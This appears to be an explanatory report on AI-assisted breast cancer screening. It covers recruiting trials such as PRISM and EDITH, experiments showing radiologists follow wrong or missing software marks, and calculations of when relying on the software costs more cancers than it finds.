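### The trials now recruiting

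PRISM, a randomised trial led by UCLA and the University of California, Davis, should fill the gap in the American evidence. According to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial will include about 400,000 mammograms, most of them tomosynthesis, from six medical centres over two years. A radiologist will read each one in the usual way, with Transpara, a deep-learning product, switched on for some examinations and off for others. Hannah Milch, who helps to lead the trial and was senior author of the UCLA study, says that clinics adopted CAD before anyone had tested it properly in practice, and that the trial is meant to avoid repeating that mistake.

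Shortly after the images are taken, a computer randomly assigns each examination to be read with or without the software, according to FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Radiologists therefore can't sort their cases by whether the software is available, a habit that caused problems in Germany. Each radiologist will read many examinations with the software and many without it, which removes the differences between sites that made Lehman's result for 107 radiologists hard to interpret.

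With about 200,000 examinations in each group, PRISM should measure the change in detection to within about 10%. A gain as large as MASAI's would be unmistakable, but one of 5% could easily go unnoticed. The trial may also miss slow changes in the radiologists. If months of working with the software make them less careful on every examination, including those without it, detection will fall in both groups and the comparison between them won't show the decline.

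The main outcomes are detection and recall, but the researchers will also track interval cancers and ask radiologists how much they trust the software. The trial started on 15 October 2025, and all six centres were recruiting by mid-2026. AI Analytics, another site that copies registry entries, lists March 2028 for completion of the main results and March 2030 for the end of the trial.

Britain's trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is larger still. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, as 张 reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The health service will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Fiona Gilbert of the University of Cambridge, who also led CADET II, is one of the trial's leaders.

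The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a trial with three groups. Women in the first have standard double reading. In the second, one person reads the mammogram and the software then acts as the second reader. In the third, the software scores the mammogram before anyone reads it, the readers can see its result, and the score determines whether one or two people read the mammogram. Disagreements in every group go to arbitration, as do examinations in the third group with very high scores. The trial will assign whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to the groups, and each of about 30 centres will use one product, chosen at random from those approved.

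Unlike MASAI, EDITH will compare two uses of the software. If the third group does better than the second, showing readers the software's output may be useful, although the two groups also differ in how many people read each case. The researchers will count finding at least one more cancer per 1,000 women as worthwhile, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will also record how readers' behaviour varies with the product, the threshold and how long they have been working.

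The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, because British women wait three years between screens. The researchers will later count those cancers and the ones found at the next screen. This later count should help to settle whether the extra cancers that software finds would otherwise have been found at a later screen, a question that MASAI left open.

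## Do radiologists follow a deep-learning reader when it is wrong?

In experiments, radiologists often follow wrong advice from a deep-learning reader, or from a program presented as one. The most worrying errors again involve cancers that the software fails to mark. Ten British readers found about 70% of these cancers when reading alone and about 40% with the software. But these experiments included far more software errors than a clinic would see, so they can't show how many cancers radiologists miss in ordinary screening by relying on the software.

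### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* the first test of how radiologists reading mammograms respond to wrong advice that seems to come from AI. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a newly developed AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves.

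Each suggestion was a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale for grading findings on a mammogram. Its main categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer). The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
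|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, and experience made a difference only when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and gave the correct category for about 20% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. That is roughly what would happen if they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They may have been slightly better at telling them apart, because they could also have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category.

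The percentages count any wrong BI-RADS category as an error, whether or not it would change the woman's care, so the drop from 80% to 20% does not mean that radiologists missed 60% more cancers. A BI-RADS category "is not a diagnosis", according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). It isn't a recall decision either. If a radiologist chooses category 4 when the right answer is 5, the woman will normally have a biopsy either way. If the radiologist chooses 2, the woman goes home, possibly with an undiagnosed cancer.

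The experiment also had no unaided readings, so its results can't separate the benefit of right suggestions from the harm of wrong ones. If the radiologists would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time on their own, right suggestions would have raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40 points or less. If they would have scored 80% alone, the whole gap between their scores with right and wrong suggestions would come from the wrong ones lowering their score.

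Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The researchers' measure of this bias averaged 4.0 for them, 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one. Errors in this direction tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

People may defer to human advice in much the same way. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

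### Where radiologists look when the software is usually right

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested a real product in a Dutch experiment, using a set of cases they had not filled with AI errors. They tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists, who read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, the product used in the American PRISM trial. Half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Transpara gave each examination a risk category and scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The radiologists had to click a button to see where those regions were.

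The radiologists were more accurate with the software. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, a statistically significant gain. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was significant. They spent about 30 seconds on each examination with or without the software.

However, they divided that time differently. With the software, they looked at the cancers for an average of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, counting only the area near where their eyes came to rest.

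The radiologists took about as long to find the lesion as before. Hall reports in *Mammography Study* (2025) that the researchers think this is because the radiologists began with their usual search, with the risk category in view, and switched on the marks later. This resembles second-reader use, except that the risk category could influence the first search. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that a low score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score prompted a more careful second look.

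Radiologists who look at less of the breast could miss a cancer that the software has left unmarked, but this experiment was poorly suited to detect such misses because the software made few errors for them to follow. In an accompanying editorial, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the software alone did better than the radiologists using it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. At a threshold that flagged half the women without cancer, it would also have flagged every woman with cancer. Because the software did better alone, the radiologists must also have sometimes overruled it when it was right.

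### Cancers that a commercial product missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) in Nottingham studied what happens when real software fails by collecting examples of its failures. They recruited ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 cases without software, then read the same cases six weeks later with a product from the Korean company Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes both times.

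The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms for 14 of the 20 women without cancer, so it was wrong about nearly half the cases. The readers were using software that performed much worse than it would in a clinic, as in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment with CAD. But the errors were real ones made by a commercial product, unlike those in Dratsch's experiment.

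| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, 14 women with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers without the software and five or six with it. Both changes in the table were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004).

The fall in sensitivity is easier to interpret than the one in Alberdi's experiment. The same people read the cases both times, so a difference in skill between groups cannot explain it. The cancers were also clearly visible, since most of the readers' unaided decisions about them were correct, whereas some of the cancers in Alberdi's experiment were probably impossible to see.

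The changes in the readers' eye movements were much smaller. On the cancers that the software missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about one stop every half minute. On the false alarms, each stop lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers put less effort into searching when the software failed to highlight the right area, and so did not detect the lesion.

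The average number and length of stops don't establish that readers missed cancers because they didn't look at them. One fewer stop in half a minute seems too little to explain four or five more missed cancers out of 14, unless the lost stop was often the one on the cancer. Readers may instead have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because it had no mark. Recordings like Taib's could in principle help decide between these explanations by showing whether each reader's eyes reached each cancer and how long they stayed there.

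### Did the missing marks cause the drop?

All ten readers read the cases first without the software and then with it, so anything else that changed over those six weeks could have affected the comparison. Researchers usually avoid this by having half the readers start with the software.

Memory and practice are unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity. A reader who remembered a case after six weeks would probably repeat the earlier answer, making the two readings more alike. Practice should improve performance on the missed cancers.

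A more serious possibility is that readers were generally less willing to recall women when they used the software. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both happened. Readers recalled 79% of the women with false alarms when they read alone and 61% when they used the software. On the simple bell-curve model, a shift of that size would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, but it actually fell to 39%. The shift could therefore account for over half of the drop, much as it could in Alberdi's experiment. The rest would be a poorer ability to tell these cancers from normal tissue.

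The software may itself have caused the shift, for example by reassuring readers. If the shift came only from repeating the test, readers should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly, so results for those cancers would be a useful check. The eye-tracking results slightly support the idea that the software was responsible, since the researchers found changes only where it was wrong, even though the order and gap were the same for every case. But this evidence is weak, because the changes were small and the software had cleared only six normal cases.

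The large share of errors in Taib's experiment could have affected the result in either direction. Readers who noticed how often the software was wrong would have relied on it less, so readers in a clinic, where errors are rare, might miss an even larger share of the cancers it leaves unmarked. But in Taplin's experiment with CAD, where the software failed at its normal rate, radiologists missed only about a fifth of the unmarked cancers that they had found without it, compared with nearly half in Taib's.

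The readers had little experience with AI, and Taib and colleagues tested only one product. They described their work as a pilot study whose results should inform the design of later studies, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

The rise in specificity seems to show that readers can resist a wrong mark. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, argued in an editorial on Taib's study that experienced readers had used good judgment about false marks but had been misled by missing ones.

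Readers may have been following the software even when they dismissed its false alarms. It marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so many of its false alarms had low scores. In one example, it placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman when they read alone, but only two did when they saw the marks. They may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that the spot was probably harmless, in which case the software led them to the right answer.

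A French experiment provides better evidence that readers resist wrong marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists, acting as second readers, the boxes that a first reader had drawn on mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either the software or another radiologist, chosen at random, and all the boxes looked alike. In half of the cases, the radiologists knew which of the two had drawn the boxes. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

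When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the software. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not.

Missed cancers were harder to correct than false alarms. Across human and software first readers, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Second readers can check and reject a box drawn around normal tissue, but they have no box to direct them to a missed cancer.

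Scepticism towards the software also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct marks on cancers. All 13 were the software's, and the readers dismissed no correct marks made by a radiologist. They had good reason to distrust the software, because they had received a summary of its accuracy and common failures before they started, and it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did. But they could not always tell its correct marks from its false alarms.

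Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false marks anyway. But they don't want the software to make more marks, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. The simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the software's threshold for marking a finding, which produces more marks. CAD had this problem, and only more accurate software can avoid it.

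### Advice that was wrong by one category

The Milan study *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiologists adopted a wrong suggestion from the software, and whether the order of reading mattered. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds, at least a month apart. They read alone in the first round, with the software's suggested category in the second, and with both that category and a heatmap in the third. The heatmap was a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image had most influenced the software.

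The researchers changed 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. They chose such a small change so that the wrong suggestions would be plausible. In half of these cases, the radiologist saw the suggestion before making a decision. In the other half, the radiologist decided first and could then revise the decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results:

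| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion shown before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first decision to match a wrong suggestion | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Reading the mammogram before seeing the advice gave these radiologists almost no protection against wrong suggestions. The second row is the stronger evidence that the advice influenced them, because there the radiologist had already given the right answer and then abandoned it. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong suggestion seen at the start might have chosen the same category alone, especially when it is only one step from the right one. Kunar's students, by contrast, did better with misplaced boxes when they searched first. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check whether a box surrounds a cancer, but choosing between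 neighbouring categories is often a matter of judgment.

Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the mammogram and record their impression before they see the software's advice. The record would at least show how often the advice changed a decision, but the paper's own figures give little reason to think that reading first would prevent the errors.

The heatmaps appear to have halved how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions, but this result is less certain. The heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, so familiarity with the images may have helped. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 40% lower with heatmaps, while the raw counts imply a drop of about 60%.

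The heatmaps may also have been more useful in this study than they would be in practice, because the researchers created the errors by altering the category after the software had analysed the image. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could conflict with the altered category and alert the radiologist to the error. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap is more likely to support the mistake. Dratsch's system also displayed heatmaps, and the radiologists still did badly when its suggestions were wrong. Pesapane later warned in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the software found something, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

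When the researchers left the suggestions unchanged, accuracy rose from 86.2% for radiologists reading alone to 90.1% with suggestions and heatmaps. Radiologists in the Dutch experiment also did better with the software's ordinary output.

### Does experience protect readers?

Experienced radiologists seem somewhat less likely to follow the software when it suggests the wrong category. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions they saw before deciding, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. But each Milan group had only two radiologists, and the difference was only seven decisions (25 out of 60 compared with 18 out of 60). Dratsch's study is better evidence because it compared groups of 11 and five radiologists.

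Experience did not prevent the losses on unmarked cancers in Taib's study, where half the readers had worked in the field for 14 years or more. A plausible reason is that knowledge helps readers reject a suggestion that looks wrong, but they cannot apply it to a cancer they have not noticed. The study had no inexperienced group for comparison, and less experienced readers might have lost even more.

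These results seem to contradict the reanalysis of the British CAD trial, in which the best readers' performance fell most with the software, but the studies differed in two ways. Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers by their accuracy on one set of films, whereas the newer studies grouped them by experience, and experienced readers are not always the most accurate. The software's errors also differed. In the CAD trial, the best readers did worse on cancers that were hard to detect and that the software often left unmarked, whereas in Cologne and Milan the software suggested the wrong grade for a mammogram. Nobody has yet tested whether the most accurate readers' performance falls most when a deep-learning reader misses a cancer.

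Less experienced radiologists may also gain more from deferring to the software when it is right. Pesapane cites a study, published a week after Taib's, in which software brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

Radiologists defer to the software for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their answers after seeing the software's output. When they changed a category, they were about equally likely to say that the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software, whose agreement had made them surer without necessarily giving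 them new evidence from the image.

Training in AI has not reliably prevented such errors in other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given wrong suggestions by a language model still reasoned less accurately about written cases. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

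### Which findings repeat those from CAD?

The four main experiments gave radiologists different kinds of advice and used different comparisons, so their percentages are not estimates of the same thing.

| Study | Readers and cases | Errors in the advice | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch | 27 readers, 40 cases after ten for training | Researchers supplied 12 wrong categories | Cases with right suggestions | Correct category fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |
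| Gommers | 12 readers, 150 cases | The software's own, not deliberately increased | Same readers without software | AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and readers searched less of the breast |
| Taib | 10 readers, 60 cases | The software's own, in 28 selected cases | Same readers without software six weeks earlier | Sensitivity on missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |
| Pesapane | 6 readers, 200 cases | Researchers shifted 60 suggestions by one category | Same readers alone, then with heatmaps | Readers followed about a third of wrong suggestions, and a sixth with heatmaps |

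The earlier finding repeated most clearly is that readers with software miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. Readers with CAD recalled between a fifth and a half fewer of these cancers than readers without it, and the 45% reduction in Taib's experiment is within that range. The narrower search in the Dutch experiment also matches an earlier result, in which untrained volunteers looked at less of each image when a simulated CAD system marked targets for them. In Taplin's, Alberdi's and Taib's experiments, readers with software also recalled fewer women without cancer, which would not happen if they used marks only to add recalls.

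Readers also seem to have trouble noticing when the software has become less reliable. Several readers in Alberdi's study believed that a much worse version of CAD was as good as before. Clauser warned that radiologists used to a reliable AI system might overlook a decline after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

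AUC improved in the Dutch experiment, whereas a similar score barely changed in Nishikawa's experiment with CAD. The errors in Cologne and Milan also have no close equivalent with CAD, because CAD did not suggest a category. A radiologist using a newer product that suggests one can adopt a wrong grade as well as overlook an unmarked cancer.

The German PRAIM study gives a rough idea of the losses in ordinary screening. Radiologists may have missed about 16 cancers because the software tagged the examinations as normal, or 44% of the cancers they would otherwise have found among the tagged examinations. The fall in Taib's experiment was almost the same, at 45%, though the match may be partly luck because the German figure is so rough. The software tagged few examinations with detectable cancers as normal, so the loss was small among 260,739 women.

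## When is relying on the software a mistake?

Relying on the software is a mistake for patients if it causes readers to miss more cancers than it helps them find, unless the time or false recalls saved make up for the loss. If the software marks nine cancers in ten, a fairly small gain on the marked cancers could outweigh a loss on the unmarked ones even as large as the one in Taib's experiment. If it marks only seven in ten, the gain would have to be much larger. Nobody knows how large the loss is in ordinary screening, and the laboratory figures could be too high or too low.

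### The case for trusting a missing mark

Most women at screening don't have cancer, and good software rarely leaves a visible cancer unmarked. A reader who looks less closely at examinations without marks may therefore save effort and lose little. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) defended the readers in their experiment this way in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They cited research on warning systems by the psychologist Joachim Meyer, and argued that failing to react to a hazard because no alarm sounded isn't necessarily an error, since it may be a reasonable trade-off.

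In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separates two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, such as recalling a woman because the software marked her mammogram. Reliance means not acting when it gives none, such as dismissing a shadow because the software didn't mark it. On this account, a reader could be too sceptical of marks and also too trusting of their absence.

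A missing mark is evidence against cancer, so ignoring it wastes information, but how much weight it deserves depends on the lesion. Suppose a reader gives a doubtful shadow a 10% chance of being cancer and thinks the software marks a quarter of similar but harmless shadows. In the British trial with 50 readers, CAD marked 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the harder ones. If the shadow resembles the easier cancers, a missing mark lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to under 3%. If it resembles the harder ones, the chance stays at almost 10%, because the software misses such cancers about as often as it leaves harmless shadows unmarked.

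A reader can sensibly rely on the software for lesions it handles well, but has to know which those are. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that experience alone will teach this. Readers learn that the software is fallible, but also that it is usually right. They also learn its weaknesses best on the kinds of cancer they find without its help.

People don't adjust their trust very well even in simple tasks. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task, modelled on running a production line, with a warning light of varying quality. The students improved with practice and partly adapted to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the students were judging,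 as marks on a mammogram are.

The German PRAIM study gives a rough idea of how much time radiologists can save by relying on the software. They spent 14 seconds less on examinations that the software had tagged as normal than on those with neither a tag nor an alert, which adds up to nearly 600 hours over roughly 150,000 tagged examinations. They may have missed about 16 cancers as a result, or one for every 36 hours saved. By comparison, ordinary reading finds a cancer about every hour and a half, assuming 30 seconds per examination and six cancers per 1,000 women. The saving per missed cancer is probably smaller than 36 hours, because the tagged examinations were easier and radiologists would have read many of them quickly anyway. Patients benefit only if radiologists use the saved time for something that helps patients.

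### Gains on marked cancers, losses on unmarked ones

Whether readers find more cancers overall depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of cancers that the software marks, g the rise in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and l the fall in their sensitivity on the unmarked ones. Then:

net change in sensitivity = q × g − (1 − q) × l

(In the earlier formula for sensitivity with CAD, l was the loss as a share of all cancers, which here is (1 − q) × l.)

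The British trial provides a check on the formula. CAD marked 75% of the cancers, and readers gained about 1.5 percentage points on these and lost about 2.1 on the others. The formula gives a rise of 0.6 points (0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 2.1), close to the half-point rise the investigators measured.

Readers break even when g equals l × (1 − q) / q. The table shows the gain they need for two values of l: the 32-point fall in Taib and colleagues' experiment and the 7.3-point fall in Taplin's experiment with CAD.

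| Share of cancers marked | Gain needed if l is 32 points | Gain needed if l is 7.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 70% | 13.7 points | 3.1 points |

A mark helps only if the reader would otherwise have missed the cancer, which limits how much CAD can improve detection. In the British trial, unaided readers missed about 14% of the cancers that CAD marked. If that is typical, software that marks 70% of cancers and lowers readers' detection of the rest by 32 percentage points would break even only if readers acted on almost every mark on a cancer they would otherwise have missed.

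The radiologists in Nishikawa's study acted on about 29% of correct marks, which would give a gain of about four points on the cancers the software marks. With that gain and a 32-point loss on the cancers it doesn't mark, the software would have to mark at least 89% of cancers to break even. With Taplin's loss, it would have to mark about 64%. These figures combine experiments with different readers and software, so they are only a guide.

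In the French double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers would have had 29% fewer misses (32 instead of 45) if they had accepted the 13 correct marks they dismissed.

If nobody reads the examinations that the software clears, every cancer among them is missed. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* works through such a case. The software ruled out 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141 and missed 82, so leaving those examinations unread would lose the 141. Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers among the examinations that the software kept for human reading. If they now found half of those, the net loss would be 108 cancers, and if they found all of them, it would be 75. At that setting, only the work saved could justify leaving examinations unread.

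### Better software may be trusted more

Improving the software may not reduce the harm, because l may rise as readers rely more on software that is usually right. Suppose that q rises from 70% to 90% and l rises from 10 points to 32 as a result. The loss would rise from 3.0 cancers in every hundred to 3.2. Readers would still do better overall, because the improved software marks more cancers.

Radiologists may defer to software more as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have become too trusting, or they may have learned that the software was usually right. These figures also measure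 compliance with the software's positive findings, rather than reliance on its negative ones. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative findings, but that doesn't show that they relied on them, because most of those scans presumably had no clot.

Better software could also make l smaller. If the only cancers it leaves unmarked are ones that no reader can see, relying on it won't make readers miss any more of them. The danger arises when readers trust software that still misses cancers they would have found alone. To judge the risk, a clinic therefore needs to know both the software's sensitivity and how many of the unmarked cancers its own readers would catch.

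### False recalls need a separate calculation

The formula covers only women with cancer, and readers who rely on the absence of marks may also recall fewer healthy women. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of this in the British trial. Readers who had been unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they read it with CAD. There was no similar shift for cancers.

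For women without cancer, let f be the share whom the software wrongly marks. Readers may recall more of these women because of the marks and fewer of the others because there are none:

net change in the false recall rate = f × rise among marked women − (1 − f) × fall among unmarked women

In the British trial, the software marked about 82% of the normal cases. The false recall rate rose by about one percentage point among these cases and fell by 5.8 points among the rest. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate barely changed.

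Percentage points of sensitivity and specificity can't simply be added, because so few women have cancer. Among 20,000 women, about 100 have cancer and 19,900 don't. A one-point fall in sensitivity therefore means one more missed cancer, while a one-point rise in specificity means 199 fewer false recalls. In Taplin's experiment, sensitivity fell by 1.2 points with CAD and specificity rose by about three. If those changes carried over to ordinary screening, 20,000 women would have about one more missed cancer and 600 fewer false recalls.

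Some people would accept that trade, because it would take hundreds of false recalls here to find one more cancer, whereas Freer and Ulissey's practice made about 19 additional recalls for each additional cancer it found. But the makers of CAD promised something else, and a woman whose cancer is missed doesn't benefit from shorter waiting lists for other women. The fall in sensitivity was also small enough to be chance, and readers' specificity in a test set is a poor guide to their specificity in a clinic.

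### Would the losses be as large in a clinic?

The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary screening. The 14 unmarked cancers in Taib and colleagues' study were fairly easy to see, and readers working alone found about 71% of them. Taplin's experiment sampled cases from ordinary screening, and radiologists working alone found only 37% of the visible cancers that CAD had left unmarked. If readers using CAD missed about 45% of the cancers they would have found alone, as in Taib's study, l would be 17 points instead of 32. Software that marks 90% of cancers would then need a gain of only about two points to offset the loss.

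Readers in a clinic know that a woman may die if they miss her cancer, and they usually have her earlier mammograms to compare. According to Hall, the readers in the Dutch experiment by Gommers and colleagues had neither earlier examinations nor other clinical information. In many European programmes, a second reader may find what the first misses, although both may be relying on the same software.

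Results from test sets can mislead in other ways. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy in practice. They also cite evidence that radiologists judge images differently depending on how common a disease is in the set.

Other features of the clinic could make the loss larger. If five in every 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks 90% of the cancers, one examination in 2,000 contains an unmarked cancer. Someone who reads 50 examinations a day would encounter such a cancer about every 40 working days, and would usually not find out at the time if they missed it. In between, they would see thousands of normal examinations on which the software correctly found no cancer. Readers in an experiment see too few cases and get too little feedback to learn the software's true error rate, and although readers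 in a clinic have more time to learn it, they have almost no failures to learn from.

Cancer is also much rarer in the clinic, and people are more likely to miss rare things. Using the software to remove low-risk examinations would help less than one might expect, because cancer would still be rare among the rest. In his editorial on the Dutch experiment, Jeremy Wolfe assumed that about 0.4% of North American women at screening have cancer. Removing half of the examinations, without losing any cancers, would raise that to only 0.8%, as Hall reports. To raise it to 10%, the software would have to remove 96% of them. Wolfe wondered whether readers would still behave as though cancer had become much more common. If they did, triage could help them more than the small rise suggests.

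Experiments can't show which of these influences matters more, and there are still few results from single-reader clinics. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American practice that compared 21,630 screening examinations from before it introduced Transpara with 24,520 from after. At five cancers per 1,000, each group would contain only 100 to 125 cancers, so a rise or fall of about a quarter in detection could be due to chance. The result is therefore compatible with a useful gain, no effect, or a net loss.

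### Chest X-rays: too little weight, and the wrong kind

In mammography experiments, readers often followed the software when it was wrong, but an experiment with chest X-rays seems to show the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance that patients had various abnormalities. The X-rays came from 324 patients, and the radiologists saw each one with or without the predictions of CheXpert, a deep-learning program, and with or without the patient's clinical history.

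CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the predictions, but the estimates did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, did make them more accurate. CheXpert's average effect combined gains and losses. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent improved the radiologists' estimates, while uncertain predictions made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who had been confident, usually correctly, that no abnormality was present.

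To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Such a person converts the chance of disease into odds and multiplies them by the strength of the new evidence. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition:

log odds after seeing the prediction = b × log strength of the prediction + d × log odds before

A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the software's prediction (b) and their own judgment (d). The radiologists gave the software too little weight relative to their own judgment (b was smaller than d). They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

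A radiologist can underweight the software's advice and still follow it too far, as an invented example shows. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the software gives an output that is five times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. If the output were independent evidence, it would lower the odds to 1 to 45, or about 2%. But the software has responded to the same faint features as the radiologist, so it adds little new information, and the right answer is about 8.5%. A radiologist who gives the output only half its apparent weight (b = 0.5) arrives at just under 5%, which is too small a change for independent evidence but too large a change for evidence that overlaps this much with the radiologist's own.

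The same mistake could affect mammography, where cancers that are hard for readers to detect tend to be hard for the software to detect too. When a reader is unsure about a faint cancer and the software doesn't mark it, the missing mark seems like a second opinion but adds little independent evidence.

Seeing the software's predictions can make radiologists' decisions worse because they double-count evidence they share with the software. Underweighting the predictions, which they also do, could not have this effect on its own. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the software or to the software alone. In the Dutch mammography experiment, the software did better alone, and AuntMinnie quotes Wolfe as writing that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation."

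One objection to the chest study is that nobody knew for certain which patients had which abnormalities. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, who could be wrong. The researchers reply that many of these conditions have no definitive test, and that the results held when they defined the right answer in several other ways. The participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had first read the X-rays, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

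*Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)*, by another team, reanalyses the radiologists' data alongside its own experiment and also finds that people give AI advice too little weight. A separate reanalysis by Yu and colleagues found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the software, which is a reason to be cautious about the British finding that CAD harmed the best readers.

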